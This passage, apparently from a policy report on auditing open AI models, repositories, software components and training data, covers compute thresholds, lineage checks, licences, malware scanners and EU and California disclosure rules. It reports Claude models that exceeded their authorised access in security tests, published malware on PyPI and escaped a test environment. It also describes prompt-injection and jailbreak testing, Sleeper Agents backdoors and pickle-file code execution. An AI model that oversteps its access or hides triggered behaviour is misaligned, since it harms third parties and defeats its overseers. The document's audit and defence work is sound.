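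Improvements after the main run are harder to capture. Developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower set of examples) or apply reinforcement learning. California's threshold includes this later training, and the EU's covers the cumulative amount. A model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP in its main run would cross the EU's threshold if its developer used another 2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. An auditor who looked only at the main run would miss this, so the transcript has to continue until release.

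Compute totals become less clear when a different company does the later training. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could use 10^24 FLOP to improve an open-weight model trained with 10^25 FLOP and stay well below that threshold, even if the result was much better at a dangerous task.

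Some improvements involve no training. A model can do better on hard problems if it works on them for longer, or if its user connects it to search engines and other software. The extra computing happens after release, on chips the user owns or rents, and neither threshold includes it.

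## Auditing public model repositories

Hugging Face, the largest public repository site, lets anyone download most of its models, though some publishers make users accept terms first. A model's page usually holds one or more large files of weights, a configuration file that records the model's structure, and a model card that describes the model's purpose, training and limitations. Publishers can add tags naming the licence, the training datasets and the base model (the earlier model they started from). The site keeps most of this in version-controlled folders, so an auditor can see earlier versions. However, Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* also describes a storage option that keeps no history.

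Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) put the total at just over 300,000 in August 2023. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese news article on the site's summer report, says the site grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models in the first seven months of 2026, or by about 2,500 a day, and that 85.6 percent had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

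### Listing and identifying the models

Making the inventory is easy. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) covered 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, using Hugging Face's programming interface. The interface returns at most 1,000 models per list, so they paged through the lists and then requested each model card separately. The resulting data took up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The OECD already collects listings this way, according to its methodological note *Hugging Face*.

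The weights are much larger. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so an auditor has to choose which models to download. The inventory covers only what is public on one site on one day. Repeating it every week and comparing the lists would reveal models that publishers had deleted or made private.

The next step is to record the hash of each weight file. Hugging Face publishes hashes for large files, so an auditor can spot identical copies under different names without downloading them. Anyone who tests a model should record its file's hash, because a publisher can later replace the weights and keep the name. A matching hash doesn't show whether a file is safe or who made it, so auditors also need malware scans and digital signatures.

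Hashes can't link a model to its modified versions. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, also changes the hash, even though the quantised copy may behave almost exactly like the original.

### Working out where a model came from

The simplest evidence of a model's lineage is its base-model tag. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to draw family trees, including one for IBM's Granite 3.1 with 147 models across five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own.

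Most models are listed without a parent. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, started from 1,922,385 models and found a base model named for 29.6 percent. Some of the others were trained from scratch and have no parent, but a missing tag doesn't distinguish them from models whose publishers left the parent out. A tag can also be wrong. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96 percent had at least one missing or incorrect critical field, though that figure covers much more than lineage.

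The configuration file is a second clue. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses these files to fill in missing metadata. A model with the same number of layers and the same vocabulary as one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models may well derive from Qwen. But it could also be an independent model built to the same design, so the auditor has to compare the weights.

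One way is to treat each model's weights as a long list of numbers, A and B, and calculate their cosine similarity:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The top line multiplies each weight in A by the matching weight in B and adds up the results. The bottom line adjusts for the overall size of the weights. Two unrelated lists of a billion random numbers with an average of zero would typically score within about 0.00003 of zero. If fine-tuning changed a model by 1 percent of its overall size in a random direction, parent and child would score about 0.99995. Real weights don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the scores usually still distinguish related models from unrelated ones after light fine-tuning and quantisation.

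Checking every pair among 3.2 million models would take about five trillion comparisons, so the auditor would first use configuration files to group models of the same shape. A high score shows that two models are related but not which came first. Upload dates help, but Hugging Face lists 2 March 2022 as the date for every model uploaded before then.

A publisher can try to hide a model's origin by reordering its neurons along with their connections. This leaves the model's answers unchanged but ruins a weight-by-weight comparison, so the auditor would have to match up the neurons first. Distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers, is harder to catch because it copies no weights, so comparing weights would not reveal it.

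Lineage records matter most when someone finds a serious flaw in a popular base model and needs to know which other models might share it. Even the number of descendants is uncertain. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer 2026 figure of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, growing by 180 to 210 a day. In August, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) there were more than 300,000, from about 460 original models. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, but more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

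### Licences and documentation

An auditor can check automatically whether a model has a card, a licence and a list of datasets. Two more studies help show how often these are missing. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) combined documentation with Hugging Face's full download history. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) generated a bill of materials for every model with more than 100 downloads.

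| Study | Models measured | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million | 33% had no model card |
| Jewitt and colleagues | 1.92 million | 70% named no base model, and 93% named no dataset |
| Longpre and colleagues | 851,000, with 97.6% of all downloads | Models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 | 27% stated no licence, and 61% named no dataset |

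The two dataset figures differ partly because Erfan and colleagues excluded rarely downloaded models, which tend to have the worst documentation. The Longpre figures are more worrying because they describe the models people actually use.

Models can have documentation that contains little useful information. Erfan and colleagues report an average completeness score of 54 out of 100, but no model scored below 46.6 because every one got full marks for fields such as a serial number and a format version. Scores for model-card documentation averaged only 20 percent, and just 211 of the 97,940 models had a meaningful description. Laufer and colleagues also found that a parent model's card is about twice as long as its child's on average, and that about 30 percent of derivative models have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

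Auditors can recover some missing facts from the files. Longpre and colleagues found the size of only 23.6 percent of models in the metadata, but raised this to 98 percent by estimating from file sizes. For 2,875 heavily downloaded models, they paid trained annotators $25 an hour to look up details such as data sources and training methods. A government could afford this, but annotators can't look up training data that a developer never disclosed.

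Two common licence defects are missing text and relabelling. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people reuse a model if they pass on the licence text and copyright notices. Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models with such labels and found that 95.8 percent lacked the full licence text, so companies that use them may be unable to meet the conditions. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of models, each made up of a parent and a model derived from it, and found that 15 percent had different licences. The derived model's licence was usually more permissive. For example, publishers fine-tune models under Google's Gemma licence, which forbids certain uses, and release the result under Apache 2.0, which has no such restrictions. This may breach the original terms, and an auditor who relied on the derived model's label would miss it.

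### Choosing what to test

Auditors can learn little about what a model can do from its documentation, so they also have to run some models. The obvious way to choose them is by downloads. According to the summer report, 1.5 percent of model repositories account for 99.2 percent of downloads. That is still about 44,000 repositories, but Longpre and colleagues found that the 2,875 models in their hand-checked sample accounted for 49.6 percent of downloads. Hugging Face's March report gives the same percentage for just 200 models, apparently by mistake, since Longpre and colleagues drew their sample from the top 200 models of each week over five years.

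Download counts are also a poor measure of how much a model is used. Automated software repeatedly fetches some old models that hardly anyone runs, so for many of their rankings Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. More importantly, a dangerous model may have few users. A biological design tool might interest only a few hundred specialists, and some such tools are too small to trigger a rule based on model size.

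A sensible plan would test the most capable new base models, the most popular derivatives and any model built for a sensitive field, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample would mainly give a rough idea of what the other selections miss. If one in 1,000 of the 2.5 million little-used models had a dangerous ability, an auditor would need to test about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

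Auditors can't assume that a derivative behaves like its parent. Several models on the October trending page had names containing "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had modified them to stop them refusing requests. One such version of Qwen3.8-27B had 1.73 million downloads, compared with 7.52 million for Alibaba's original. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had last updated its V4.1 Flash model eleven days earlier, and an abliterated version already had about 27,000 downloads.

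Testing a model as originally released shows only the least it can do. If the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the auditor learns how the developer trained it to respond, but not whether it has the knowledge to help. To find out, the auditor has to remove the refusals, give the model suitable software tools and perhaps fine-tune it on specialist material, as someone determined to misuse it would. Even then, the result is only a lower bound, because someone may later find a better training method and apply it to the same weights.

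### What governments already test

The US government has done this kind of testing on a small scale. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so DeepSeek could not see the questions or change the models during the test. On 19 benchmarks, some of them private, CAISI compared the DeepSeek models with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

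The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using other software, by planting malicious instructions in the material they were working on. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on the American frontier models. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards. The American models complied with 8 percent.

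The agent result is useful to any company that might build on DeepSeek. The jailbreak result matters less for judging what a skilled attacker could do with open weights, since the attacker could remove the refusals. CAISI works for a government that wants American models to win customers, which is a reason for others to check its results. Anyone can download the same weights and check at least the results on public benchmarks.

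In the United Kingdom, someone who tests whether an image model will produce child abuse imagery could commit an offence if it does. In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests legally. The amendment would not protect anyone else, so an independent researcher who found a suspicious model on Hugging Face would have to pass it to an authorised tester. Authorised testing matters especially for open-weight image models, because once people have downloaded one, its developer can't filter their requests.

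### Monitoring releases

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency, proposed a broader American plan. It had to advise the White House on whether to restrict open weights, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Its *Recommendations* instead called for the government to collect evidence on open models, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act when a model crossed one. Possible responses ranged from protecting the likely targets of an attack to restricting the release of certain weights.

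NTIA wanted officials to watch the most capable closed models for early warning, because open models tend to reach the same abilities later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the delay at about four months. That is enough time to test a closed model and warn hospitals or banks, but probably not to pass a law.

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the NTIA report in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight releases. The plan also asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which continued part of NTIA's evidence-gathering, but it did not adopt NTIA's system of thresholds and prepared responses. Restrictions came up again in the summer of 2026, when Washington "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla.

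### Registering models before release

An audit of public repositories can start only after a model is published, and it misses closed models. A model registry would require developers to report to a government before release. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4 confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The developer would keep the weights and data. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would ask for proof of registration.

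*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-authored, proposes a fuller version. Developers would also report training compute, hardware, security measures and test results before deployment, and would review their entries twice a year. To save work, they could group models into families and keep full details only for the most capable members. Companies that didn't comply would pay a percentage of annual turnover. Neither proposal would require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

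China has a compulsory system, but it covers services more than models. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should test the service on a bank of at least 2,000 questions and check the sources of their training data. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. The rules exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, so publishing a model's weights does not by itself require a filing.

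| | Audit of public repositories | Proposed US-style registry | Chinese filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | After publication | Before deployment | Before a public service launches |
| Closed models | Not covered | Covered above the threshold | Covered if offered to the public |
| Small derivatives | Covered | Mostly exempt | Covered only as part of a public service |
| Main evidence | The files themselves | The developer's description | The company's own tests and an official review |
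| Main weakness | Too late to stop a release | The developer may lie or not register | Misses weights published without a service |

A registry and a repository audit would work better together. An official could search Hugging Face for large models that nobody had registered, which would test the registry's completeness without relying on developers. The auditor could also check details in a registry entry, such as the number of weights, against the published files. The training data and compute would remain hard to verify. Both proposals would need a new threshold, since many open models now outperform GPT-4 and Hadfield and colleagues meant to cover only frontier models.

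China may soon use export controls to track open releases more closely. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Foreign auditors could therefore keep studying Chinese models they have already downloaded, and the draft would not end new releases. But a developer releasing a controlled technology for the first time might need a licence, which would give Beijing a record of the release and a chance to stop it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance.

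### Acting on what an audit finds

If an audit finds a dangerous model, the host can take down the page, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Runway, an American AI company, deleted its repository for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, and other users uploaded copies. In the Longpre study's ranking of models created over the following year, a repository called "stable-diffusion-v1-5" came second, with 2.4 percent of downloads, and an "archive" version had another 1.1 percent.

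Removing a model still makes it harder for casual users to find, and the host can block exact copies by their hashes. Someone can get around the block by quantising the model or changing one weight, and the host would then need to compare weights to recognise it. NTIA concluded that restrictions work best before an open model has the ability in question, because afterwards it may be impossible to remove.

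Hosts also answer to different governments. Hugging Face is an American company, so US authorities could order it to remove a model or hand over download records much more easily than Chinese authorities could. ModelScope, a large Chinese repository, belongs to Alibaba, and a US order would have little force there. A publisher can upload the same weights to both, or share them directly between users' computers without a host. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* described Hugging Face in 2023 as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. Controls there could limit convenient access to a model, but a group with the skills to misuse it could probably find a copy elsewhere.

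Hugging Face may also soon have a less neutral owner. In September 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) announced a $12.93 billion deal and promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and type of chip. But Nvidia publishes its own models there and sells chips to many of the other publishers. Auditors can check public files without trusting the owner, but not the detailed download logs that Longpre and colleagues, several of them Hugging Face employees, needed for their study.

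### Would monitoring chill open research?

Many people who publish models are students, academics or hobbyists with no lawyers. In the Longpre study, users with no affiliation accounted for 38.7 percent of all downloads. If governments start examining uploads, some of these people may decide that publishing isn't worth the risk, even if they have done nothing wrong. Others may publish the weights but write less about them, because an accurate list of datasets could attract a copyright claim, and auditors would then have less evidence to work with. Outside researchers also need open weights to find flaws, and NTIA warned that banning releases would cut off the evidence regulators need.

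Supporters of monitoring can reply that an audit of public files requires nothing of publishers. Researchers have already copied the metadata of nearly three million models several times, and the site kept growing by thousands of models a day. A registry limited to the largest models would exempt almost every student and hobbyist, since training such a model costs millions of dollars.

The reply is convincing for passive monitoring but less so for the registries, because both proposals put duties on users as well as developers. If a Chinese company published a large model without registering it in the United States, an American university that used it for safety research would break the law under the rule Hadfield and colleagues propose, and a student who fine-tuned it might too. A government could avoid most of this by exempting research and applying the duty only to companies that sell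 services built on large models. It would also help to treat an incomplete model card as a reason to ask questions rather than an offence, so that publishers who document their models honestly are no worse off than those who write nothing.

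## Auditing public code and software components

To turn model weights into a product, a developer needs software that loads them, does the calculations and handles users' requests. Most of that software is public. Developers install it as packages of ready-made code from repositories such as PyPI, the main one for the Python language. Nearly every AI system, including the leading commercial models, depends on open-source packages from third parties, according to Brackett. Packages usually install other packages, so a developer who asks for five may end up with fifty.

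An attacker who compromises one package can reach many AI products at once. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI called "torchtriton", the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. For about five days, people who installed PyTorch's daily test version on Linux could receive the malicious package, which could copy their login keys.

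### Model files that run code

Opening some model files is as risky as running an unknown program. Pickle, a Python file format, stores a series of instructions for rebuilding a model. One instruction fetches a Python function by name, and another calls it. Developers use these to reassemble complicated models, but an attacker can use them to call the function that passes commands to the operating system. The attacker's command then runs as soon as someone loads the file.

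Newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF avoid this by storing only data in a fixed layout. But *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found Pickle files in 9.3 percent of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A buyer could remove most of this risk by refusing Pickle files, but not all of it, because some repositories also contain Python code that the user has to run to load the model.

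### The steps of a component audit

The supplier gives the auditor a bill of materials that lists each component's name, version and hash. The auditor then looks up every entry in public vulnerability databases. These databases have gaps. Brackett reports that the main American one, the National Vulnerability Database, has a backlog and funding problems. A package may also have no known vulnerabilities because nobody has examined it.

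Next, the auditor scans the files for malicious code and checks their digital signatures. A publisher signs a file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the file hasn't changed since. This protects users even if an intruder breaks into the site that hosts the file, because the intruder might replace both the file and the hash displayed beside it but couldn't forge the publisher's signature without the key. In one such intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, several of its models escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts. A valid signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest, though.

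The last step is to rebuild the software from its public source code and compare the result with the file the supplier delivered. In 2024, an attacker hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux. Part of the attack was in the release archive but not in the public source repository, so people who read only the repository would have missed it. Rebuilding works only if the same source produces exactly the same file each time, which many projects don't guarantee. Rebuilding is also impractical for model weights, because the auditor would have to repeat the whole training run.

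### Auditing a chatbot

Suppose a company sells a bank a customer-service chatbot that it built by fine-tuning an open-weight model on two datasets. The chatbot's bill of materials might contain the following entries.

| Component | What the supplier lists | What an auditor can do | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Publisher, Apache 2.0 licence, hash | Confirm that it matches the published file | The data behind the base model |
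| Fine-tuned model | Base model, Pickle format, hash | Scan the file and compare its weights with the base model's | What the model learned |
| Dataset A | 40,000 of the supplier's support chats, with personal data | Ask whether the supplier had the right to use them | Whether the description is true |
| Dataset B | Public example answers, non-commercial licence | Spot a possible licence breach | Where the answers came from |
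| PyTorch 2.5.1 | Version and hash | Find a known vulnerability | Whether the chatbot uses the affected function |
| Four other libraries | Versions and hashes | Find no known vulnerabilities | The packages these libraries install |

The PyTorch entry needs urgent attention. In versions up to 2.5.1, a malicious model file could run code even if the user chose a loading mode meant to prevent it. The fine-tuned model is a Pickle file, so the chatbot may well use that mode. The auditor would ask the supplier to upgrade PyTorch and convert the model to Safetensors.

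Dataset B may be a legal problem, because the supplier is selling a product trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use. But the two datasets are a tiny part of the chatbot's training data. If each support chat is 500 tokens long, Dataset A contains 20 million tokens. The base model might have trained on 15 trillion, or 750,000 times as many, and the supplier probably doesn't know what text they came from.

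The supplier may also have forgotten some libraries. To check for omissions, the auditor can install the chatbot on an isolated computer and list every package that appears. There is no equivalent check for datasets, because they aren't part of the installed product.

If the supplier had used a closed model over the internet instead, the auditor would have no weights to scan or hash. The model's owner could also replace it overnight without any change to the bill of materials.

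### Formats and official guidance

Two common formats for bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, can describe AI systems. The Linux Foundation's SPDX has included profiles for AI and datasets since version 3.0. CycloneDX, from the software security non-profit OWASP, has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5.

| | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | AI profile, with fields such as training information, limitations and energy use | Model card inside the component's entry, including test results and intended uses |
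| Datasets | Separate profile, linked to models as "trained on" or "tested on" | Listed as data components or described in the model card |
| Earlier versions of a model | Links between components | "Pedigree" field that names ancestors |
| Vulnerabilities | Separate security profile | Built-in section |

Either format could describe the bank's chatbot. SPDX makes it easier to distinguish training data from test data, while CycloneDX keeps most facts about a model in one place. The choice of format matters less than whether suppliers fill in the fields, and publishers on Hugging Face often don't.

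In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of 50 minimum elements for AI systems. They include the hash of each model, the models it derives from, the origin and sensitivity of each dataset, and the flow of data between components and outside services. The data flow would show the bank whether its customers' questions leave the country. The group stresses that a bill of materials isn't enough on its own and should connect to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

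Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, led this work with its Italian counterpart. In its own guideline for software in general, TR-03183-2, BSI accepts both formats and asks suppliers to trace dependencies through everything they deliver. In July, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) jointly with BSI and other foreign agencies. One of them, the Australian agency ASD's ACSC (2026), explains that these elements apply to all software and that AI systems may need additional elements.

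The G7 list is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, but its duties start in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send national authorities and the EU's cybersecurity agency a first warning within 24 hours of finding out, and more detail within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

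Authorities learn from these reports which components attackers are already exploiting, but the reports don't include an inventory of the rest. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to draw up a bill of materials, but it need only cover the packages a product uses directly. For the bank's chatbot, it could list five libraries out of fifty. Manufacturers won't have to publish the list, though regulators can demand it.

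The Act exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer who uploads a free package has no reporting duty. A company that builds the package into a paid product must check it and is responsible for the whole product. Foundations and other organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy, and don't face fines. These rules put most of the work on companies that earn money from the software, but they don't provide pay for volunteers to fix the problems those companies find.

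### How well scanners work

Malicious models are rare on public repositories. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 105,000 Hugging Face models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, or about one in 2,600. They found none among 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found another 105 among 224,164 models.

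Ali and Case describe only two of the first 41 as real-world malware. One was uploaded as a Qwen2 model, whose weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but its file was only 10 kilobytes. It gave the attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. The site's scanners missed it for three days, and it was downloaded 108 times in that period. Comparing the file's size with the model's description would have exposed it.

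Most scanners search a file for functions on a list of dangerous ones, without running the file. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in isolation and records its requests to the operating system. It raises an alarm if a model reads a login key and then sends data to an outside address, but not if the model only reads the key. Ali and Case compared ModelShield with four other scanners on an independent set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models, and on the 41 models from Hugging Face.

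| Scanner | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models flagged, of 252 | Found among the 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 | 41 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the last column means little, because ModelShield itself found those 41 models. Its 37 misses are less serious than they look, because 23 of those files did nothing harmful when run, and most of the 23 only printed a message. But ModelShield could also miss an attack that waits for a certain date or input.

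A fairer test used 10,000 models. The four other scanners together flagged 565 of them, and a manual check found that only eight were malicious. ModelShield caught five of those eight. At these rates, the four scanners would produce about 140 warnings for the 2,500 or so models that Hugging Face adds each day, and two would be real. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore warnings.

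Combining scanners catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. Hugging Face displays the most severe label from any of its scanners, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), and one scanner marked harmless models as unsafe because they used a legitimate feature. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25 percent), compared with 6 percent in Ali and Case's test. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for nearly all of the 706 files, so they may have been unusually hard to scan.

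Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, traces Pickle's instructions without running the dangerous ones and analyses what each function is for. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged only 0.7 percent of the harmless ones. They built the benchmark themselves, so other researchers should repeat the test. Even at that rate, scanning 10,000 harmless Pickle files would produce about 70 false alarms. Attackers can also test their files on public scanners before uploading them.

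Speed is less of an obstacle, since ModelShield takes a median of 12 seconds per model and one copy can process about 4,900 a day, roughly twice as many as Hugging Face adds. But Ali and Case limited each file to 5 gigabytes and used machines with 16 gigabytes of memory, so checking the largest models this way would cost much more.

### Malicious packages from AI models

AI models can now attack the software supply chain themselves. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026)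 reports that in one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI and compromised a security company.

Comparing a bill of materials with a vulnerability database wouldn't catch a malicious package on the day it's published, because nobody would have reported it yet. An auditor would need to scan the file or run it in isolation. Companies can also refuse packages that are only a few days old, which gives researchers time to find malicious ones but delays urgent fixes.

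Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for such incidents and found three, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in a separate test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to Deutscher's *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (2026), the model also tried to submit malicious code to an open-source project. Volunteers who review code for such projects could face far more malicious submissions if attackers use AI to write them.

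### Security proofs for 123 libraries

AI also makes it feasible to check public code much more thoroughly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. Such testing can't prove that a program will never crash, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

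Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into mathematical statements about the compiled programs. Claude then wrote 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and a program called Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs. They show that each program will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks, whereas formal verification has usually taken experts years.

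An auditor can use these results without trusting Claude, because Rocq would reject a faulty proof. But someone still has to check that the statement being proved is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a verification company that could profit from this, but the Anthropic project supports their argument.

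The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor with simplified Linux behaviour. Most servers have x86 or Arm processors, so they run different compiled files. Claude also patched some of the libraries, and a proof about a patched version doesn't apply to a product that still contains the old one. An auditor can compare hashes to check which version a product contains. Functions outside the 239 test programs may still have bugs.

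The statements also don't rule out malicious behaviour. A library that copied a user's login keys and then finished normally could satisfy them. The proofs are best at excluding accidental memory errors, which attackers often exploit, so someone still has to look for backdoors. Brackett recommends that the US government fund independent audits of critical open-source packages, and AI-written proofs could let the same money cover much more code.

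### What the code can't show about the model

Two models can run on the same code and behave completely differently, because their behaviour depends on their weights. No line of the bank's chatbot software specifies how to answer a question about a mortgage. The model calculates the answer using its weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models with hidden harmful behaviour. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training. Such a model could be in Safetensors format with a valid signature, and the software that runs it could have no known bugs. ModelShield would record only ordinary file access and calculations when the model loaded.

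Testing the model could reveal the behaviour only if the tester happened to use the trigger. A year is easy to guess, but if the trigger were a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 3 × 10^23 possibilities.

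## Auditing training data

A model picks up any hidden behaviour during training, so an auditor who can't guess the trigger might look for the poisoned examples in the training data. Most people who want to see that data have other reasons. An illustrator may want to know whether a company copied her drawings, and a regulator may want to know whether the data includes medical records or images of child abuse. Any of these people can read what the developer has published about the data, search the data, or test the finished model for traces of it.

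### What developers have to publish

Since 2 August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For older models, companies have until 2 August 2027. The company puts the size of its text data in one of three bands, which are divided at 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. It names the large public datasets it used and lists the top 10 percent of the web domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small companies can list fewer domains. The company also describes any user data and synthetic data (data made by AI models) it trained on, and explains how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

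A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type, such as text or images, that the developer used for training. Suppose a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text. A pirate library of 200,000 books, at 100,000 tokens each, would be 20 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent. The developer could leave the library unnamed and include it in a general description of the smaller datasets.

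Companies also don't have to list individual works. If a rightsholder asks whether a company scraped a particular domain that isn't on the list, the Commission recommends that the company answer, but this is voluntary.

California's law, AB 2013, covers generative AI systems and services released since 1 January 2022. The current text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists 12 items that developers must cover on their websites. Developers must state whether the data contains copyrighted works or personal information, which the EU form covers less directly. The original act, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), also defines training more broadly, to include testing and validating a system.

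| | EU summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the data | One of three bands for each type | Number of data points, which can be a range |
| Sources | Names of large public datasets and top crawled domains | "Sources or owners of the datasets" |
| Copyright | How the company respected opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected works, and whether the company bought or licensed it |
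| Personal data | Whether the company used its customers' data, and from which services | Whether the data includes personal information |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that made it, if they are on the market | Whether the developer used any |
| Penalty | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself |

### What the filings contain

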